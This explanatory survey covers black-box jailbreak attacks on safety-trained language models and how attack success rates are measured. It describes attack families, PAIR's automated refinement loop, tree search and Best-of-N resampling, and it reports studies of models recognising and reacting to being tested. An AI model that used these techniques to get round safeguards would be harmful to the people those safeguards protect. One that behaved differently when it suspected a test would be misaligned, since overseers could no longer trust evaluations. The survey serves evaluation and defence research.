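# How well safety-trained language models resist black-box jailbreak attacks

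## Refusal training, jailbreaks and test batteries

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, which include a good deal about weapons, fraud, hacking and abuse. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore give them safety training, which is further training to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful help it would normally refuse.

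Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after its release in 2022, and systematic research followed in 2023. Much of that research studies black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's replies and can revise the prompt after each one. To compare how well models resist attacks, researchers use a test battery, which is a fixed set of harmful requests, attacks and scoring rules. The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attempts or requests on which the attack works.

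### How models learn to refuse

A model gets its general abilities from pretraining on text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, more deliberately chosen data. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model, and RLAIF replaces the human raters with an AI model. Developers combine these methods with safety datasets and with red teaming, in which testers try to break the model before release. The resulting model strongly tends to decline certain requests but still has the knowledge needed to answer them.

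This training is only partly effective. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) still got GPT-4 to answer such requests, and proposed two reasons their attacks worked.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* identifies competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. One attack told GPT-4 to open its reply with a phrase that a refusal would seldom follow in ordinary text. The attack stopped working when a plain greeting replaced the phrase. Another attack imposed style rules that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal,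 and reversing the rules produced no harmful answers on any prompt in the dataset.

The other reason is mismatched generalization, where pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 answered harmful requests instead of refusing them when they were written in Base64, a scheme that turns data into strings of letters and digits. It could decode them presumably because its pretraining data contained plenty of Base64, but its safety training probably included no harmful requests in that form.

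Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming and 317 more generated by GPT-4. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers. Those models and percentages are now out of date, but the paper's argument has held up better. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone won't remove a conflict in the training objective, and that a more capable model understands more formats, all of which safety training has to cover. They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

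This account is the leading hypothesis, but it is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood, and tries to define the two causes more precisely by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from compound attacks, in which techniques that a model withstands individually can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the safety data.

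### What a black-box attacker can do

A black-box attack uses only prompts and the model's text replies. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the attacker works through a chat window, cannot see weights or training data, and cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or edit earlier messages. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also allows the attacker to have programming access, revise prompts after each refusal, and practice on a surrogate model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), allows only one prompt and one reply. All three count as black-box, so readers can tell little from the label about how hard the attackers tried.

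Other attacks use a model's weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a model's internals to choose which tokens to change as they searched for a prompt suffix that makes compliance more likely. Suffixes found on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) also worked on closed ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

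### The model's refusal and the filters around it

A chatbot's refusal may come from a safeguard filter rather than the model. Many developers run these filters, which are separate classifiers that block a prompt before the model reads it or a reply before the user does. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, which change the model or its instructions, from system-level defences, which operate outside it. One reason to use both is that, as they also mention, a jailbroken model can write its answer in an encoded form that an output filter fails to recognise.

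A test through a public interface often measures the two layers together. *RefusalBench* put identical biology research prompts to 19 frontier models (the most capable available) in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's interface stood out, and 99.8% of its strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the access path rather than the model's weights, in which case those refusals don't measure how well Anthropic trained Claude.

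The same problem affects comparisons of closed and open models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index on 1 December, tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker would meet, but a gap between the two groups could come from training, filters or both. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise ranks the safeguards of deployed systems. Ubicloud, a cloud vendor, instead tried to compare models without added safeguards. It reached Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models through a proxy that added no system prompt or guardrail, but the proxy could not turn off any safeguards the provider ran itself.

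### Attack families

Researchers classify attacks in several incompatible ways. Xu and colleagues use seven types, while Maple and colleagues use a tree of four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, although real attacks often combine several. The rest of this section groups attacks by the weakness they probe.

A direct request is the base request, a harmful question asked without modification. It tests whether the model recognises undisguised harm, and it provides the baseline for all the other tests.

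Role-play gives the model a character or scene that the harmful answer would fit. It tests how the model handles the conflict between playing along and refusing, which is how Wei and colleagues explained the best-known early jailbreak persona. Hypothetical framing changes the stated purpose of the request to fiction, teaching or research, without giving the model a character. It works on models whose responses depend more on the reason given for a question than on what the answer would let someone do.

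In an instruction override attack, the user tries to cancel or outrank the model's rules. The user may openly claim an authority they don't have, or restrict the form of the reply so tightly that it leaves little room for a refusal. The attack tests whether the model puts its developer's instructions above the user's.

Encoding and other kinds of obfuscation disguise the request with ciphers, altered spelling, split words or translation into another language. These attacks are the clearest example of mismatched generalization. They also complicate testing, because a model too weak to decode the message will look robust. Wei and colleagues labeled such cases "unclear" so that they would not count as refusals.

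In a persuasion attack, the attacker openly makes the request, then argues for it, appeals to sympathy or expertise, or presents it as a routine step in legitimate work. Xu and colleagues group persuasion with other human-designed strategies that exploit the models' general tendency to be helpful.

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look innocent by itself. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) traces the weakness to both causes described in 2023. The model has learned to follow a user's instructions from turn to turn, but safety training has included little multi-turn dialogue, and red teamers have typically stayed on a single topic.

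Repeated sampling, in which an attacker sends the same request many times, takes no ingenuity. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request nearly every time may still answer it if asked enough times. Attackers can also make small random changes to spelling or word order to get more varied replies. If a test battery has the model always pick its most probable next token, as Mazeika and colleagues did for efficiency, the same prompt gets the same reply each time, and the test can't detect this weakness unless the prompt changes.

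### Automated refinement and tree search

A static attack applies a fixed transformation to the request. An adaptive attack revises the prompt based on the model's replies, and a second language model can do the rewriting. The standard example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). It requires an attacker model, a target model and a judge, which is the method used to decide whether a reply counts as a success.

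1. The tester gives the attacker model a base request and the aim of getting it answered.
2. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
3. The target model replies to that prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
4. The judge scores the reply.
5. If the score is high enough, the loop stops. Otherwise the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker model's chat history, and the loop returns to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

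The attacker model has an important advantage because it learns from every failed attempt, while the target has no memory of earlier ones. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents in query fees to find a jailbreak. One of his experiments ran 30 parallel streams of three rounds each, allowing up to 90 queries per base request.

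*Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduces TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which replaces the single line of attempts with a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes *b* variations of every remaining prompt. An evaluator model prunes the weak ones, keeping at most *w* for the next round, and the search runs for at most *d* rounds. PAIR is the special case with *b* = 1 and no pruning. In the paper's experiments, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

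Both methods test whether a model continues to refuse when an attacker keeps looking for a way around its refusals. They are less good at showing which weakness the attack exploited, since the successful prompt may rely on role-play, persuasion or anything else the attacker model came up with.

### The parts of a battery and the basic formula

A test battery needs base requests, attacks, a target with fixed settings, a judge and a rule for counting. Choosing the base requests takes considerable judgement. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems. They kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely, ranked these by how many systems had answered safely, and retained the top 75 for each type of hazard. Two reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 hazards, 264 in all, favouring short, clear requests that the attacks could transform easily. Most models refuse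 the resulting requests but some don't, which makes them a sensible choice for measuring the effect of an attack. However, the baseline failure rate depends partly on the selection and is a poor guide to everyday use.

For a given harmful behaviour *y*, Mazeika and colleagues write the attack success rate as

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

Here *x*₁ to *x*_N are the attack prompts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the target's reply to *x*ᵢ, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Averaging over behaviours gives the figure for a whole battery.

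Suppose a battery tries each of four attacks once on each of 50 base requests, for a total of 200 attempts. If the judge marks 30 attempts as successful, the ASR per attempt is 30/200, or 15%. If those 30 successes fall on 20 different base requests, the ASR per base request, counting a request as broken if any attack worked, is 20/50, or 40%. The same run can therefore be reported as 15% or 40%, which is one of several reasons published ASRs are hard to compare.

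An ASR also doesn't measure how the model behaves without an attack. The MLCommons benchmark therefore reports a Resilience Gap, the share of acceptable replies to the plain requests minus the share under attack. Across the benchmark's eight open-weight systems, Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the eight did better under attack. Those models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains.

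A model that refuses every request gets a perfect ASR of zero but is useless. Harmless requests help to detect such models, so Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same kind, giving refusals more weight.

### From AdvBench to private test sets

The first widely shared list of base requests was AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues assembled in 2023 to test their suffix attack. It gave researchers a common set of prompts, but a language model had written them and their quality was uneven. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 bomb-making requests among AdvBench's 520 entries and found others too muddled to be of much use as tests.

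HarmBench, from February 2024, standardised the attacks and scoring as well as the list of harmful behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, which overlapped too little for anyone to rank the methods. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under one set of rules, using 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 were text-only and 110 involved images. Some behaviours came with their own supporting material, so that a search engine could not easily supply the answer. The team also set aside 410 behaviours as a test set that developers were not to use for tuning attacks or defences. No attack or defence was effective in every case.

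StrongREJECT appeared the same month and went after a different problem. Many supposed jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing but produced vague or incoherent answers. Souly and colleagues wrote or selected 313 requests with checkable answers and replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is rated either 0 or 1, while specificity and persuasiveness are rated on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that complies but gets only 0.2 on both scales has an overall score of 0.2, though a simple refusal check would count it as a full success.

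*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, April 2024) paired 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics and set up a public leaderboard that states what access each attack needs. Its main addition was an archive of attack prompts and model replies, so that others could check claimed results. The test batteries are not fully independent, however. AdvBench supplied 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours, and HarmBench and a related competition supplied another 27%. About a tenth of StrongREJECT's requests also came from AdvBench.

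The industry consortium MLCommons published version 0.5 of its benchmark in October 2025, which introduced the Resilience Gap and tied the baseline to an existing safety standard. MLCommons reported that all 39 models scored worse under attack than on the plain safety test. Version 0.7 added the taxonomy of attacks, and version 1.0, in October 2026, ran the whole process from choosing requests to checking the automated judge against human judgments.

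The 2024 batteries are still in use, though sometimes in altered form. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) rates HarmBench as especially valuable for developing attacks and defences together, and Ubicloud used scoring tools from StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench on 2026 models. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry, which covers 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, draws on a leaderboard that uses a different judge and sends the 400 text behaviours as direct requests, without any attack. A good HarmBench score in 2026 may therefore show only that a model refuses plain requests. AdvBench is now used mostly as a source for other lists.

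Newer test batteries tend to be private. Developers can train against public prompts and tune against public judges, which raises scores without making a model much safer, and Maple and colleagues withhold their attack set partly for that reason. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose test items are also private, covers 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it reports a 5.7% chance of a break within one attempt for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. With private batteries, outsiders can't read the prompts and replies behind a score, as they could in JailbreakBench's open archive.

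## What an attack success rate measures

A test battery records exactly what happened on its own requests. People usually quote an ASR to support a broader claim, such as that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published ASRs often can't support those claims, because the two numbers in a comparison sometimes measure different things or measure the right thing badly.

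Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, start with an example from medicine. Suppose that in a trial 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the new treatment is better is a claim about future patients, and it uses the trial's figures as estimates. It also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, when side effects or cost might matter too. Doctors would not accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The researchers think that jailbreak papers make this kind of comparison fairly often.

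### The probability behind the rate

On their account, an ASR is an estimate of a probability, and three things fix what that probability is. A success criterion states which replies count as harmful help with a given request. A distribution of harmful requests states what attackers might ask for and how often. The attack conditions cover everything else, including what the attacker knows, how the model is set up and how many attempts are allowed. In the simplest case, with one attempt at each request, the probability is

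Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ]

Here *P* is a request from the distribution, *L*(*P*) is the model's reply, and *s* is the success criterion, which returns 1 if the reply gives harmful help and 0 otherwise.

Testers never have the whole distribution or a perfect criterion, so they approximate the distribution with a list of base requests and the criterion with a judge. The HarmBench formula in the previous section averages a judge's verdicts over such a list. How close this average is to the underlying probability depends on how good both approximations are.

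According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if it meets two requirements. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its own probability accurately. A test can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, if a tester defined harmful behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", the judge would never make a mistake, but the rate would have nothing to do with safety.

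Comparisons between types of harm are often incoherent. Papers report that a model is more vulnerable on adult content than on crime, for example, but nobody has matched the difficulty of the two lists of requests, so the difference may arise because one list is harder. The comparison would make sense if both lists came from real user traffic, because the difference would then reflect how often the model complies with each type of request in practice.

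None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate.

### One attempt against 392

The paper's clearest case is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who proposed an attack called generation exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, the suffix search introduced by Zou and colleagues, and concluded that their own attack was more effective.

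Chouldechova and colleagues examined how Huang and colleagues had measured each attack's success rate. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of search on each request, kept the final suffix and generated a single reply. For their own attack, they tried 49 settings and sampled eight replies at each, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one.

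So 0.31 is a one-shot rate, where each request gets one scored attempt. The 0.89 figure is close to a best-of-392 rate, where a request counts as broken if any of 392 attempts succeeds. It is not exactly that rate because the scoring model sometimes picked the wrong reply, though this lowered the rate only modestly in Chouldechova and colleagues' own runs. GCG needs the model's weights, so it is not a black-box attack, but the counting problem is the same for any kind of attack.

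The size of the advantage is easy to work out. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.01 and *N* = 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly count as broken. These figures don't show that generation exploitation is the better attack, though it may be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to score 392 of the 500 suffixes from GCG's search so that GCG also gets 392 chances.

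They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. They sampled 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests at each of the 49 settings, then added two higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the replies became more random. Most of the attack's apparent success therefore came from drawing many replies from a more random model. The evidence for this was less clear on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

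Researchers sometimes use the same name for different counting rules. Suppose an attack consists of five prompt templates, and each template works on a different two of ten requests. Each template has an ASR of 20%, but the attack as a whole has an ASR of 100% if success with any template counts. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one variant breaks (100% here), while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the success rate of the single best template (20%). If a tester picks the best template using the same requests that supply the final score, some of its success will be luck that doesn't carry over to new requests.

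Readers often can't tell which rule a paper used to calculate its attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the ASR were frequently ambiguous and that released code often omitted the calculation. The figures usually can't be corrected afterwards without a log of every attempt, so the team ran new experiments instead of reanalysing old ones.

### Plain resampling as a baseline

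If repetition accounts for so much of an attack's success, a jailbreak method should have to outperform simply repeating the unmodified request. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 chances per request, but their baseline was a single reply to each unmodified request.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests the same number of tries. They sampled 50 replies to each of the study's 160 published requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest-looking models in the original comparison, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6, so repeating the unmodified requests apparently worked about as well as the strongest attack and better than most of the others.

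There are several reasons to be careful with the 0.83. The two teams used different judges, so a gap as small as 0.05 means little. A temperature of 2.0 is very high, and chat users can't normally change that setting. The request list was also easy, since Llama 2 7B Chat had answered 31% of the requests on the first try in the original study. Resampling would probably succeed less often on a stricter list.

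Anyone who reports a best-of-*N* rate for a new attack should still report the success rate from *N* draws of the plain request under a high-randomness setting, and the attack should clearly do better. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a tougher baseline, Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced as an attack in 2024. It makes a small random change to the prompt before each attempt, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals.

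### The same one-shot rate, different risks

The formula for repeated attempts applies to one request at a time, and a model may refuse some requests every time and others only nine times in ten. Two models with the same one-shot rate can therefore respond very differently to a persistent attacker. The table below shows this for three imaginary models, all with a one-shot rate of 2%.

| How the 2% arises | Best of 1 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
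|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance per attempt | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The model in the last row answers a small, fixed set of harmful requests and refuses the rest, so repeating a request doesn't help an attacker. The model in the first row looks equally safe when each request is sent once, but an attacker who scripted a hundred tries at each request would get answers to most of the list. Sending each request once can't distinguish these models because it doesn't measure how much the replies to the same request vary.

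This also explains the temperature experiment. When a model's replies are nearly deterministic, each request either always works or never does, as in the last row, and further attempts add nothing. More randomness lowers the probability of success for requests that always worked and raises it slightly for those that never did. The average barely changes, but far more requests now have some chance of succeeding, and a small chance per attempt adds up over 49 attempts. The per-request results in Chouldechova and colleagues follow this pattern. At higher temperatures, the probability of success fell for many requests, while for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above it.

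### Predicting the rate for a larger number of attempts

Measuring a best-of-1,000 rate directly on a few hundred requests takes hundreds of thousands of replies, each of which needs a verdict. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues noticed that the success of Best-of-N jailbreaking grew with *N* along a nearly straight line on suitable logarithmic axes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this growth and uses it in a prediction method called SABER. In the paper's notation, ASR@*N* is the best-of-*N* rate, so ASR@1 is the one-shot rate.

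In SABER, each request has its own probability *θ* that any one attempt succeeds. Feng and colleagues assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The distribution's mean, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the expected one-shot success rate.

A request with probability *θ* survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *θ*)^*N*. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of requests that are still unbroken:

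1 − ASR@*N* = [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × [Γ(*β* + *N*) / Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, the expression simplifies to the scaling law:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

The unbroken share shrinks as a power of *N*, and *α* sets the speed. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−*α*), which halves it if *α* is 0.3 and cuts it to a tenth if *α* is 1. A small *α* means that many requests lie very close to zero, where even a large number of attempts makes slow progress. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small *α* as a sign of rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

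To use the law, a tester makes *n* attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the values of *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. The version that Feng and colleagues found most accurate in most of their tests then starts from the measured rate at *n* and needs only *α*:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose 100 attempts break 40% of the requests and the fitted *α* is 0.3. The predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.60 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. If *α* were 0.6, the predicted rate would be about 85%.

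Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks: random changes to the text, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to rewrite prompts. They ran each attack against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini and had two judges score every reply, which made twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then tried to predict ASR@1000 from samples of 100.

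The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Both figures appear in the abstract and match the averages of the twelve rows in the results table. The 1.25 in the paper's introduction doesn't match the table.

The baseline does badly because it treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability when it applies the formula for repeated attempts. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break. If the request's true chance per attempt is one in 500, it has about an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts. SABER uses the counts from all the requests together, and its estimates imply that some requests with no successes are hard to break rather than unbreakable.

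SABER also underestimates more often than it overestimates. Its largest error was for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

Comparing attacks at a single value of *N* can mislead, because the better attack at ten attempts may not be the better one at a hundred. In the experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM beat the random text changes when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had broken 92.6% of the requests against ADV-LLM's 75.2%, as scored by the HarmBench judge. The fitted values of *α* were 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, whose suffixes worked quickly on a good share of the requests but had little success with the rest.

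Feng and colleagues also reverse the calculation to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, they used 200 attempts to predict that reaching 95% would take about 466, and the true number was 484. In the other two cases they report, they predicted 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223. The number of attempts is perhaps more useful than a percentage because it helps in estimating what an attack would cost.

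In the paper's simulations, when testing was limited to 10,000 attempts and parameter values were typical, the estimate of *α* was most precise at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Existing batteries contain far fewer requests, so their users have to make more attempts on each. The results remained reasonably accurate with fewer requests. Cutting the list from 159 to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9.

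### What the extrapolation assumes

The scaling law assumes that attempts at the same request are independent and equally likely to succeed. This fits an attacker who sends random variations in parallel without interruption. A provider that bans accounts after repeated violations may stop the attacker before attempt 1,000, so the law can overestimate the attacker's success. Adaptive attacks also break the assumption. The attacker model in PAIR is given its earlier failures, so its tenth prompt should have a better chance than its first, and a curve fitted to independent attempts would underestimate that chance.

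A pure Beta distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that hard refusals or safety filters may make some requests unbreakable for a given attack, and offer a version for that case. If a share *u* of the requests can never break, this version multiplies the predicted rate by 1 − *u*, so the rate levels off at 1 − *u* instead of approaching 100%. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 tries.

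This may matter a lot for the best-protected systems. Feng and colleagues tested no frontier models because of the cost, and results from the two models they did test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, are a poor guide to how a strong filter changes the distribution. Even on these two models, the Beta distribution passed their statistical checks in only nine of the twelve combinations. One result was borderline and two failed, though the predictions for the two failures were still close, which is somewhat reassuring.

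Each new attempt gives the model another chance to give harmful help, but it also gives the judge another chance to mistake a refusal for a success. Suppose a judge wrongly marked one harmless reply in a thousand as a success, and its errors were independent. For a model that never gave harmful help, it would count about 0.1% of requests as broken after one attempt and about 63% after 1,000. In Feng and colleagues' results for random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1000 was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other.

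### Harmful requests that break no rule

All the calculations so far take the list of requests as given. If complying with a request would do no harm, counting "successful" attacks on it measures nothing, however carefully it is done.

Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of Chu and colleagues' list of requests because models answered so many of them without any attack. The 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories, were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Yet the models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't harmful. Several requests in the adult content category were ordinary questions, such as how the subscription model of adult websites works.

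The team then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with only one of them would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving it enough detail to do so. Llama 3 replied to some of these by asking for more information, and it refused the one clear violation.

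Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on political requests succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and they seem to be right. Some of the requests asked for things a provider might reasonably want to restrict, but most may not have broken any rule, so the figure can't show how often the models broke one.

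A list like this also distorts comparisons between models. A model that answers harmless questions about politics gets a worse score than one that refuses them, even if the first model handles dangerous requests better. Testers can fix this by checking, for each request, that a compliant reply would meet the success criterion, which is tedious but only has to be done once per list. The same paper recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack, since a judge that errs more often on one model's replies can create a false difference in ASR.

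### When a model recognises the test

An ASR could also mislead if models behave differently under test than in ordinary use, and models can tell the two apart to some degree. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and found that these could separate test prompts from real ones. The classifiers also correctly labelled current safety evaluations as tests. This shows that the model's internal activity contains this information, but not that the information affects whether the model refuses.

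One way to check whether models behave differently under test is to tell them that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 plain HarmBench requests to 35 open-weight models with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unmodified requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the result doesn't show that the models are safer only when someone is testing them. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes them more cautious.

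Telling a model that its reply will be reviewed can make it more or less likely to refuse, depending on the model. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post, reports on a system prompt saying that safety researchers were about to review the reply. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its written reasoning on the prompts behind this comparison, so a tester who searched the reasoning for signs of suspicion would have found nothing. The mention of a review may have made the requests look like legitimate research to Claude, in which case it worked more like a mild jailbreak than a warning.

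Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, avoided this difficulty by changing the models instead of the prompt. In three open-weight models, they located internal signals that accompany reasoning about being tested, then edited the weights to strengthen or weaken those signals. They saw no significant change in compliance on HarmBench requests, although they warn that their judge may have missed partial answers. They then gave the models harmful tasks that involved calling a tool, such as forging a university transcript. On tasks that named real institutions, weakening the signals raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 20.1% to 41.8% but lowered QwQ-32B's from 36.2% to 28.8%. A test might therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, depending on the model.

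These three experiments mostly used direct requests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect on jailbreaks. It used 55 jailbreak-style requests, chosen because they led Qwen3-32B to mention testing most often, and collected 500 replies to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning described the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning described it as a test of its safety.

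These large differences are correlations. An openly malicious request could make the model both suspect a test and refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal. Differences between requests explain part of the gap, since it shrinks from 45 points to 35 when each request counts equally. Zhuang and Aranguri looked for a causal effect by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but the paper reports the direction of that effect inconsistently. The figures come from one model on requests selected because they raised suspicion unusually often, so they give no basis for adjusting a published ASR up or down.

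## Human checks of automated judges

A large test produces more replies than people can read, so researchers usually use a program to judge which ones are successful jailbreaks. They check this automated judge by having people label a sample of the same replies and comparing those labels with the judge's. In published checks, judges have agreed with people between about 50% and 95% of the time. Much of this variation seems to depend on which replies the researchers chose for labeling.

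### Kinds of judge

The simplest judges count an attack as a success if the reply doesn't open with one of a list of stock refusals. This method takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to judge whether a reply carries out a harmful request. HarmBench's classifier, built from Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the reply, and outputs yes or no. General moderation classifiers are a poor substitute because they detect harmful content, so they may flag an abusive reply that doesn't answer the request or miss a dangerous answer that is politely worded.

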